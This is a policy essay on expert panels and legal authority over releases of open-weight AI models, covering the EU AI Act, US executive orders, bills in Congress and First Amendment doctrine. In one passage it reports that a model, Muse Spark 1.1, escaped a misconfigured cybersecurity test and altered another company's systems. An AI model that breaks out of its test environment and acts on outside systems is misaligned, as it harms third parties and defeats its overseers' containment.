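The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission chooses up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of their interests. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert has to set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

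The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to. Once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states, it can demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The Act itself sets no deadline for a response and does not require the Commission to explain inaction. The panel is therefore weaker than the EU's medicines committee, since the Commission must explain in detail any disagreement with that committee's opinion. The standard from the Pfizer case may not help the panel much either. That case arose under rules that normally required the institutions to consult their scientists, whereas the Commission can restrict an AI model without consulting the panel.

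The panel has one advantage over the FDA's committees in that it can raise an alarm without being asked. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

### What recall means for published weights

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

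The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from writing certain technical documents if the licence is genuinely open and the weights and basic information about the model are public. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which include the most capable open-weight models on the EU market. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

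The power to recall models has limits. The Act defines recall for AI systems, the products built on models, as returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use. A developer can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with weights that other people have already downloaded. National authorities can still act against companies that build unsafe products on such a model.

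The Commission could make a difference only before publication, and the Act gives it a chance to. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be well before release. The panel could then send an alert, and the Commission could try to restrict the model. But the developer doesn't have to wait for either of them, so one that finished its tests quickly could publish while the experts were still asking for documents.

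### The voluntary American review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a review of new AI models. It orders officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

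Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models. So the reviewers can comment on a model but cannot block its release, and the developer can lawfully ignore their comments. The order also gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

Companies may nevertheless find the review hard to ignore. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns afterwards, and that OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the rules. The Commerce Department had cut off access to Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, so executives knew the government could restrict their models. A voluntary review backed by that threat may influence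 a release more than a formal advisory panel would. Outsiders cannot tell how much influence it has, because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. It left out open-weight models, but news reports differed about which ones. Ramkumar wrote that open models made by US companies were exempt. A Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that Chinese models were exempt. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, citing two people familiar with the discussions, made no distinction by country.

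These accounts are consistent, and the best guide is Reuters' report that the review leaves out all open-weight models, wherever they come from. Ramkumar also reported that only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities would go to the government, which would exclude Chinese models whether or not they were open-weight. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an exempt model might still have to undergo review if its abilities increased sharply.

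The US government tests AI models that their developers can switch off but exempts open-weight models, which developers can't switch off once they are released. This is backwards if the aim is to catch mistakes that nobody can correct. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a misconfigured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would have exempted it from the review.

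The administration has some arguments for exempting open models. Such models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, and a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to volunteer for NSA tests. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play. But Kimi K3 had come close to the best American systems only weeks earlier, so the usual lag was a weak reason to exempt all open models.

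The secrecy also drew objections. On 9 September, 28 groups signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some details, but wanted the standards, structure and requirements made public. They wrote that a framework shared only with the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulator and put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. The objection to secrecy is fair even if the review is only advisory, because outsiders who can't find out what the reviewers test for can't later compare their advice with what happened.

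### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Under the accord, internal and external auditors are to assess safety, and a committee of each company's board is to be involved. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

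The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If an auditor tells a company that a model is unsafe, the company can still legally publish the weights. Doing so would break a promise to the president, which may matter to a firm that needs export licences or government contracts. The accord could also provide a basis for a future law, since companies that already employ auditors would find it harder to argue that audits are impossible.

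### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of serious incidents. It does not require an official or panel to approve a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's revisions removed that ban, and the final act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure and incident reports, much as California's law does.

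As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general license private expert organisations to check whether AI developers met safety standards. A certified developer would gain a defence if someone later sued it over an injury. The findings would not be binding, so a developer that failed could still release its model, but without that defence. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

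Certification of this kind is a stronger incentive for developers that expect lawsuits they would be likely to lose without it. It could therefore work badly for open weights, because an injured person might struggle to prove that the original developer, rather than whoever altered the model, caused the harm.

### What the bills in Congress would allow

The proposals in Congress differ mainly in whether a government body could refuse a release or only look at the model first.

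| Proposal | Could a public body stop a release? | Who could overrule it? | Time before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in an emergency | Presumably the courts | No fixed period reported | In the House, under revision |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Access alone would not allow it | The developer, unless the board gets a further power | 45 days' access | Blocked in September |
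| Secure A.I. Development Act | Not if the developer has handed over what the bill requires | The developer | At least 21 days' access | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Yes, for certain models that the government judges unsafe | Federal courts | Not settled | No agreed bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, by refusing approval | Presumably the courts | None reported | In committee |
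| National AI Charter Act | Yes, by refusing approval | Presumably the courts | None reported | An outline, not yet a bill |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. Under the bill, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess how developers manage risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These assessors could not halt work on a model or its use themselves. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

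The EU chose this arrangement, in which experts report and an official decides. The emergency standard is sensible for a closed model, because the secretary can wait for signs of harm before acting. It fits open weights badly, because the danger may look possible but not imminent before publication, and an order would come too late afterwards.

Two bills from Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, focus on early access to models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he introduced with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, would create an AI Safety Board and give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in September. Early access is valuable to a panel, but it does not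 by itself give the panel authority to block a release.

Warner's July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would set up a different board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes the bill's testing as mandatory.

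At the minimum rate, that fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. It could be far harsher for a small open-weight developer, because published weights remain available forever. If the fine ran until the last copy disappeared, it would never end, so Congress would need to specify whose copies count. The fine would apply to a developer that skipped the process, but not to one that published after the NSA had found a danger.

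Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a tougher version of the same idea in September 2025. His bill would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory evaluations and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Senate negotiators' draft would go beyond access and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on the draft with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar,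 the senior Republican and Democrat on the Commerce Committee's side of the talks.

If this power applied to open-weight releases, it would be the closest American equivalent of a panel with binding authority over the release of weights. But the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and had published no text. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under the bill. A threshold that covered only those three would leave out Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights more freely.

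### Approval for every advanced model

Two proposals from the left would routinely require permission. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that could escape human control and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers of qualifying advanced models would need the department's approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, and that some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

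On 1 October, Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington released an outline of the National AI Charter Act, which is modeled on bank charters. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Before releasing high-risk systems, they would also have to show in isolated government testing facilities that the systems were safe and get federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

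Both schemes amount to one-way vetoes. The charter adds a political veto for the largest companies, since Congress could decline to vote. That could give a developer more reason to please legislators than to satisfy the engineers running the tests.

Jayapal would also require an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has a similar requirement and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. No developer can guarantee the shutdown of a model whose weights others have downloaded. Applying such a requirement to open-weight models would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most capable ones, though neither proposal mainly concerns openness. A clear rule about open weights would be better than an unintended ban.

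### The argument over federal approval

Cairncross made the administration's case against approval in August, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished writing it. Trump wrote in September that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Industry groups have narrower worries. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association, told ArcaMax in June that the audits and data-sharing rules in a House draft could put companies' trade secrets at risk.

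The pace of AI development is a bigger problem for a law that fixes technical standards than for a body that judges individual models. Congress could give an agency the power to refuse dangerous releases and let it update its tests. But an agency with that much discretion would be less predictable, and a president could more easily use it against companies he dislikes.

Supporters of approval point out that the present system already involves much discretion and little law. In August five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing, warning against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones looked more predictable. The heads of the AI companies have warned that their products could do terrible harm, and a company deciding whether to release one has a financial stake in the decision. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade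 Commission, endorsed Jayapal's outline. She argued that AI companies "should be no different" from banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must satisfy public requirements before they can operate, Broadband Breakfast reported.

The comparison with drug and reactor licensing is strongest for AI models that can't be recalled after release. Regulators require approval for drugs and reactors even though they can later pull a drug from pharmacies or shut down a reactor. The comparison is weaker on expertise, because drug and reactor reviewers have decades of experience and fairly settled ideas about what a good test looks like. An AI agency would start with neither, and might refuse harmless models out of caution or approve dangerous ones because it had asked the wrong questions.

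The hardest objection is that if Washington refused an American company permission to publish a model, a foreign developer, such as a Chinese laboratory, could release a similar one a month later. MacCarthy answers that a US ban could still reach hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the American cloud companies that rent out computers. He adds that the United States would have more leverage over China if every model, open or closed, had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market.

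He is partly right. A model with trillions of weights needs expensive servers, so a ban on renting them would inconvenience many users. But smaller models run on equipment that people own, and a laboratory that gives its weights away may not care about losing American customers. An American veto would therefore prevent the most harm when the refused model was clearly ahead of anything available abroad, and very little otherwise. Courts might also limit what Congress can do, since publishing weights may count as speech.

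### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was prominent in the campaign. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though some of them may have been concerned about local data centres and have no opinion on model weights.

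The House plans that followed were mostly unfinished. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would add audits for AI that helps build its own successors. Ro Khanna of California planned a bill to prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. More than two dozen members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate malfunctions and help write legislation but has no power over companies. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

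The bills introduced so far will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A new bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. On 4 December AP reported that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on the main ideas for a bill, or on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

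Public opinion may make a deal easier. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Audits and incident reports seem a more likely basis for a deal than a power to refuse releases, since they have some support in both parties and the companies have already accepted auditors. A power to refuse releases would be harder to pass, and the open-weight developers with the most to lose from it have already won one exemption from the White House.

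## What US law allows a binding panel to do

If Congress let a federal panel refuse the release of model weights, the first developer it turned down would probably sue. The developer could argue that appointed experts may not hold such power without supervision by a higher official, and that publishing weights is speech, which the government may rarely stop in advance. The Supreme Court addressed the first argument in a 2025 case about preventive medicine, but no court seems to have settled the second.

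### Advice that became law

The US health department created the Preventive Services Task Force in 1984 to tell doctors which preventive services, such as screenings, were worth offering. Its 16 members are unpaid experts who serve four-year terms. They review the evidence on a service, publish a draft, take public comments and vote on a grade. An A means high certainty of substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of moderate net benefit.

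For its first 26 years, the US Preventive Services Task Force issued grades that nobody had to follow. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers to cover every service graded A or B without charging the patient. More than 40 services have such a grade, including statins, nicotine patches and several cancer screenings. The members' work hardly changed, but their votes now bound private insurers. Under the act, members should also be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

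In 2020 four individuals and two businesses who objected to covering some of these services sued. The lead plaintiff, Braidwood Management, ran a wellness centre in Texas and insured about 70 employees. It relied on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president must nominate, and the Senate confirm, the government's "principal officers". A department head may appoint "inferior officers" because somebody above them directs their work. The Senate had not confirmed the Task Force's members, so if nobody directed their work, they held their posts unlawfully and their grades could not bind Braidwood.

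Two lower courts agreed. The appeals court reasoned that the members could not both be free from political pressure and answer to a political appointee. The government had first argued that the members were not officers at all. By the time of the appeals court's ruling, it argued instead that they were inferior officers under the health secretary, who reappointed all of them himself in June 2023 to fix the problem.

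### Why the Task Force survived

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* on 27 June 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two powers the health secretary has over the Task Force.

The secretary can dismiss the panel's members at any time, because he appoints them and no statute limits their removal. He can also stop a recommendation before it binds anyone, since insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly recommended service. During that year he can ask the members to reconsider, replace those who refuse and put the question to their successors. He can instead direct that the recommendation not take effect, or issue a regulation under which none takes effect until he approves it. The federal vaccine committee already works under a rule of that kind.

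The members were therefore inferior officers. The majority read "independent" to mean free from the influence of the universities, hospitals and professional bodies that members come from. Even if the word also meant free from political influence, it would protect members only while they formed their recommendation, and the secretary could still block that recommendation.

The ruling preserved free preventive care for more than 150 million people with private insurance, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025). But it also allowed a politician to block anything the panel recommended.

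Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that Congress must speak clearly if it wants a department head to appoint officers without Senate confirmation. The majority had found that permission by combining a 1999 law, which let a lower official "convene" the Task Force, with a 1966 plan for reorganising the health service. Thomas thought Congress had meant the experts to be independent of the secretary, presumably because they were better placed to judge the science. He noted that the government's own website had said the Task Force's work did not need the department's approval.

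Thomas has the stronger argument about what Congress expected in 2010, since hardly anyone then described the Task Force members as the secretary's subordinates. In his view, the members answered directly to the president, who could dismiss them. The whole Court therefore accepted that experts who make binding federal decisions must answer to someone politically accountable, but the justices disagreed about who that was.

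### The patent judges

Four years earlier the Court had applied the same principle to a more court-like panel. Panels of at least three administrative patent judges can cancel patents. The commerce secretary appoints the judges and may remove them only for cause. No official could reverse their decisions. Arthrex, a medical device company that had lost a patent this way, argued that the judges held the power of principal officers without the Senate's approval.

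In *United States v. Arthrex*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) held by five votes to four that a department head could not appoint patent judges whose decisions the director of the patent office had no power to reverse. The Court struck out the limit on review, so the director can now reverse a panel's decision, but it kept the panels and did not require Senate confirmation of the judges. Thomas (2021) dissented, objecting that the Court had never before found that Congress broke the Constitution by letting a department head appoint an officer.

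The government had argued that the director could already influence decisions indirectly, for example by assigning a case to judges likely to decide it his way. The majority replied that such manoeuvres blur accountability. It said they deprive the parties of the unbiased judgment of experts without making any accountable official answer openly for the result.

This is in tension with *Braidwood*. The majority quoted the same passage with approval, but found the Task Force lawful partly because the secretary could replace members until he got the answer he wanted. Replacing members lets an official present the new members' vote as expert judgment, instead of taking responsibility for reversing the panel.

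### What the secretary has done since

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who won the case, has controlled the Task Force mostly through its meetings and membership. His department cancelled the July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the November one. By May 2026, half the Task Force's seats were empty and it had not met for more than a year, according to Luhby (2026), *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*.

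That month Kennedy dismissed the chair, John Wong, and the vice chair, Esa Davis. He wrote to them that he wanted to avoid uncertainty about the validity of the panel's future actions, and that the dismissals were not because of their performance. HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026) reported that officials told them the previous administration had appointed them "prematurely", and that both accepted an invitation to reapply. Caution about the paperwork was understandable, since a lawsuit over appointments had reached the Supreme Court. But if timing was the only defect, Kennedy could presumably have reappointed the two, as his predecessor did with the whole panel in 2023.

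Wong and Michael Silverstein, a former chair whose term had ended in March, also said the administration had stopped the Task Force from publishing a recommendation in favour of self-testing for cervical cancer. They have reason to be aggrieved, but they were in a position to know. If they are right, the public never saw the recommendation or a reason for rejecting it.

On 17 September Kennedy named eight new members, half the full panel, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). He had already dismissed every member of the federal vaccine committee in 2025 and chosen their replacements.

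None of these reports describes Kennedy reviewing a published recommendation and rejecting it in his own name, which is the majority opinion's model of accountability. He has had no need to, because a panel makes no recommendations when it does not meet.

### Who would stand above a panel on weights

A federal panel with binding power over weight releases would therefore probably need an official above it, such as the commerce secretary, who could set its rulings aside. The nuclear licensing boards already meet this condition because the commissioners can reverse their decisions.

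The official's power to overrule the panel would matter most to a court when the panel refuses a release. Braidwood had complained that the secretary could not force the Task Force to award an A or a B. The majority answered that this hardly mattered, because insurers remain free to do as they wish when the Task Force withholds such a grade. A panel on model weights, by contrast, restricts a developer when it refuses a release. On the Court's reasoning, the official would therefore have to be able to overturn refusals, but a court might not require a power to reverse approvals. US law would then guarantee the official's power to allow a release, which nobody can later undo.

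Congress could avoid this by making the panel's members principal officers, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, as the nuclear commissioners are. Confirmation is slow, though, and the president could probably dismiss members who refused a release he favoured. In summer 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, already treated *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal, as lost.

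A less exposed arrangement lets an official overrule the panel openly but not dismiss its members at will. The patent judges kept their protection from dismissal after *Arthrex* because the director could now reverse their decisions. The *Braidwood* majority also mentioned, without criticism, a law under which members of certain federal research ethics boards can be removed only for neglect, malfeasance or other good cause. If Congress used the same wording in an AI law, an official who disagreed with the panel would have to overrule it publicly instead of dismissing its members. It is uncertain whether today's Court would still accept that protection, but nothing in *Braidwood* forbids it.

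### Are weights speech?

Courts applying the First Amendment are most suspicious of prior restraints, which include rules requiring official permission to publish. Requiring a panel's permission to publish model weights would be a prior restraint if publishing weights counts as speech.

The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the United States controlled the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The State Department refused permission for both the program's source code and his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounted in Lawfare in 2024. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another.

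Rozenshtein thinks weights are different, because they work mainly as instructions to a machine and people don't read them to learn what their author meant. Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. A law restricting them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The article acknowledges that the point is contestable.

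Much of the scholarship is about model outputs rather than model weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that the government should not decide what a model may say. Salib (2024) argues that AI output is not protected speech because it expresses neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's, but he accepts that the First Amendment applies less strictly to laws on tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is sympathetic to regulation, but even it does not claim that weights fall wholly outside the First Amendment.

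A court could well treat model weights as speech and still let a panel block their release. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Weights seem to fit that reasoning better than source code does. Researchers publish them for others to study, but a panel would refuse a release because of what the model could help someone do.

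### The film censor's safeguards

If weights are speech, a licensing system for them can be lawful only if its procedures protect the speaker. The Supreme Court set out the required procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have passed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the state's review process lacked these protections.

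| Safeguard | What Maryland did | What it would mean for weights |
|---|---|---|
| The censor must, within a short fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court | A refused film stayed banned until the exhibitor won in court, however long that took | The developer could publish at the deadline unless the government had sued |
| The censor must prove that it may suppress the work | The exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judge | The government would have to prove its case against the release |
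| A court must decide quickly | The law did not ensure a prompt ruling; in one reported case the first took four months | The law would have to make a fast ruling possible |

The Court did not object to requiring exhibitors to submit films before showing them. It also allowed a brief restraint while a judge considered the case, as long as the restraint only preserved the status quo. That helps a panel reviewing the release of model weights, because nobody outside the company has the weights before release. Maryland added deadlines to its law, and its censors kept working until 1981.

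An appeals court applied the same safeguards to Bernstein's software in 1999. Two of the three judges found that the export rules failed, partly because an applicant's appeal within the government had no firm time limit and the final decision was not open to judicial review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed its rules. A law on weights could still face the same objections. Under *Braidwood* and *Arthrex*, an official must be able to review the panel's decisions, while the *Freedman* rule limits how long the panel and the official can take in total. The year that the health secretary has to consider a recommendation would be far too long under that rule.

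The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, issued without going to a judge first, shows how far current practice is from these standards. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic! Satanologist stress-tests the First Amendment!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or licensing system and objected that the government had not told the public what the specific threat was or which statute it was relying on. The order covered access to models on the company's own servers. Refusing to let a developer publish would raise the speech question more directly.

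### Should Congress add the safeguards anyway?

Vagle's October 2026 proposal would have Congress put First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts. This is prudent because, if Congress left them out and a court later held that model weights were speech, the ruling could invalidate the whole system, perhaps during a dispute over a dangerous model. Protections such as a fixed deadline for decisions and the right to appeal to a judge would also give companies less reason to fear that an official was punishing them for their politics.

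Rozenshtein's position supports the opposite view. If publishing weights is not expression, developers have no general right to do it, and Congress need not treat a safety panel like a board of film censors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that licensing would probably survive even if weights were protected. The paper, which describes itself as a starting point, came out of a mentoring project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far tighter control of AI. Later rulings also give this view some support. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system for Chicago's parks did not need the full *Freedman* procedure, because officials did not judge what speakers said. A panel that measured only a model's ability to help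 build weapons could claim the same treatment.

The opponents' strongest objection is the practical difficulty of review. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but a serious test of open weights requires fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, which may take weeks. The burden of proof is a bigger problem. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, whereas under *Freedman* the government has to justify a refusal. RAND's review found that most families of open-weight models were released without the tests a panel would need. If the government had to prove danger with evidence that the developer never collected, it would often lose, and the developer would publish the weights the same day.

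Congress could reduce the problem and keep the safeguards by requiring developers to submit specified test results and starting the review period only when the file is complete. Even the film board could require a film to be submitted for review. A developer that had not run the tests could not apply, so the panel would not have to prove anything about a model it had not seen. A court might still strike down a list of tests so long that it amounted to a ban. On balance, Vagle's approach seems safer, but only if Congress defines a complete file.

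### Panels outside the federal government

A state panel would not be subject to the Appointments Clause, which covers only federal officers. It would still be subject to the First Amendment, which binds the states as well and applied to Maryland's board of censors, a state body.

A panel that a company creates by contract or in its bylaws avoids both limits. Its members hold no government office, and the First Amendment does not stop a company from deciding what it will publish. Meta's Oversight Board can order Meta to remove posts without going to a judge, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without an elected official being able to reverse its decision. University ethics boards can also refuse research that their institution wants, largely because their members do not hold federal office.

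The private panel has this freedom, but it has authority only over companies that agree to it, and each company usually decides which questions the panel may hear and whether to keep funding it. The panel cannot compel a rival to hand over test results or fine a developer that walks away. The public has no official to vote out if the panel wrongly blocks a release, and people harmed by a release it wrongly allows were never party to the contract.

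The constitutional limits can also apply if the government relies on a private or advisory arrangement. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for the young. The commission could not ban anything, but it mentioned in its letters its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this supposed advice was censorship without the necessary safeguards. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models currently exempts open-weight models. If officials extended the review to those models and hinted that a developer who ignored the reviewers might face export controls, the developer could cite that case, though it would first have to show that the threat was real.

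## Designing a panel for open-weight releases

Whoever sets up a panel on open-weight releases has to decide which mistakes matter most and who should answer for them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reviews the options for companies, and was written before OpenAI's board-level safety committee and the EU's scientific panel existed. Schuett and his colleagues thought a board whose decisions bind the company would probably reduce risk more than an advisory one, but they expected many companies to refuse to create a binding board because they would lose power.

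### The case for a veto

Most of the case for a veto is that weights "come with no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). If a developer publishes weights against advice and the danger proves real, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures that others would have to take, such as identity checks at the sites that host copies. An advisory panel can help only before release, and the developer can ignore its advice.

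The irreversibility of an open-weight release is a reason for a strict standard, but a developer could apply a strict standard to itself. A panel's mistaken approval is also as permanent as a developer's mistaken release. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board's review. That could happen with an advisory panel, but it seems more likely when the panel's approval amounts to official permission.

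Commercial pressure is the better reason for taking the decision away from developers. Özcan and colleagues argue that a company can profit from giving a model away, because free models turn its rivals' products into commodities and can increase demand for its own other products. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel complain in a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that release decisions rest "solely on the judgment of their developers". OpenAI at least tested a deliberately corrupted version of gpt-oss before publishing the model. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

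Commercial pressure is a strong argument for a law that gives a panel a veto over every developer's releases, because each developer could then be careful without losing customers to a careless rival. It is a much weaker argument for a company's own panel, because a veto that one company accepts by contract does not bind its rivals.

Schuett and colleagues note that an advisory panel can still put pressure on a company by publishing its advice or threatening to resign, and that employees and shareholders can protest. Their example shows the limits of resigning. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the board. Members can resign only once, and their resignation would not stop a company from publishing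 a model's weights the same day.

Governments could also reward safe releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that Washington promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Whoever judged whether models met the safety standard would have a lot of influence without being able to block a release. The money would matter less to a company that expected to earn more by releasing its model early.

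### The case against a veto

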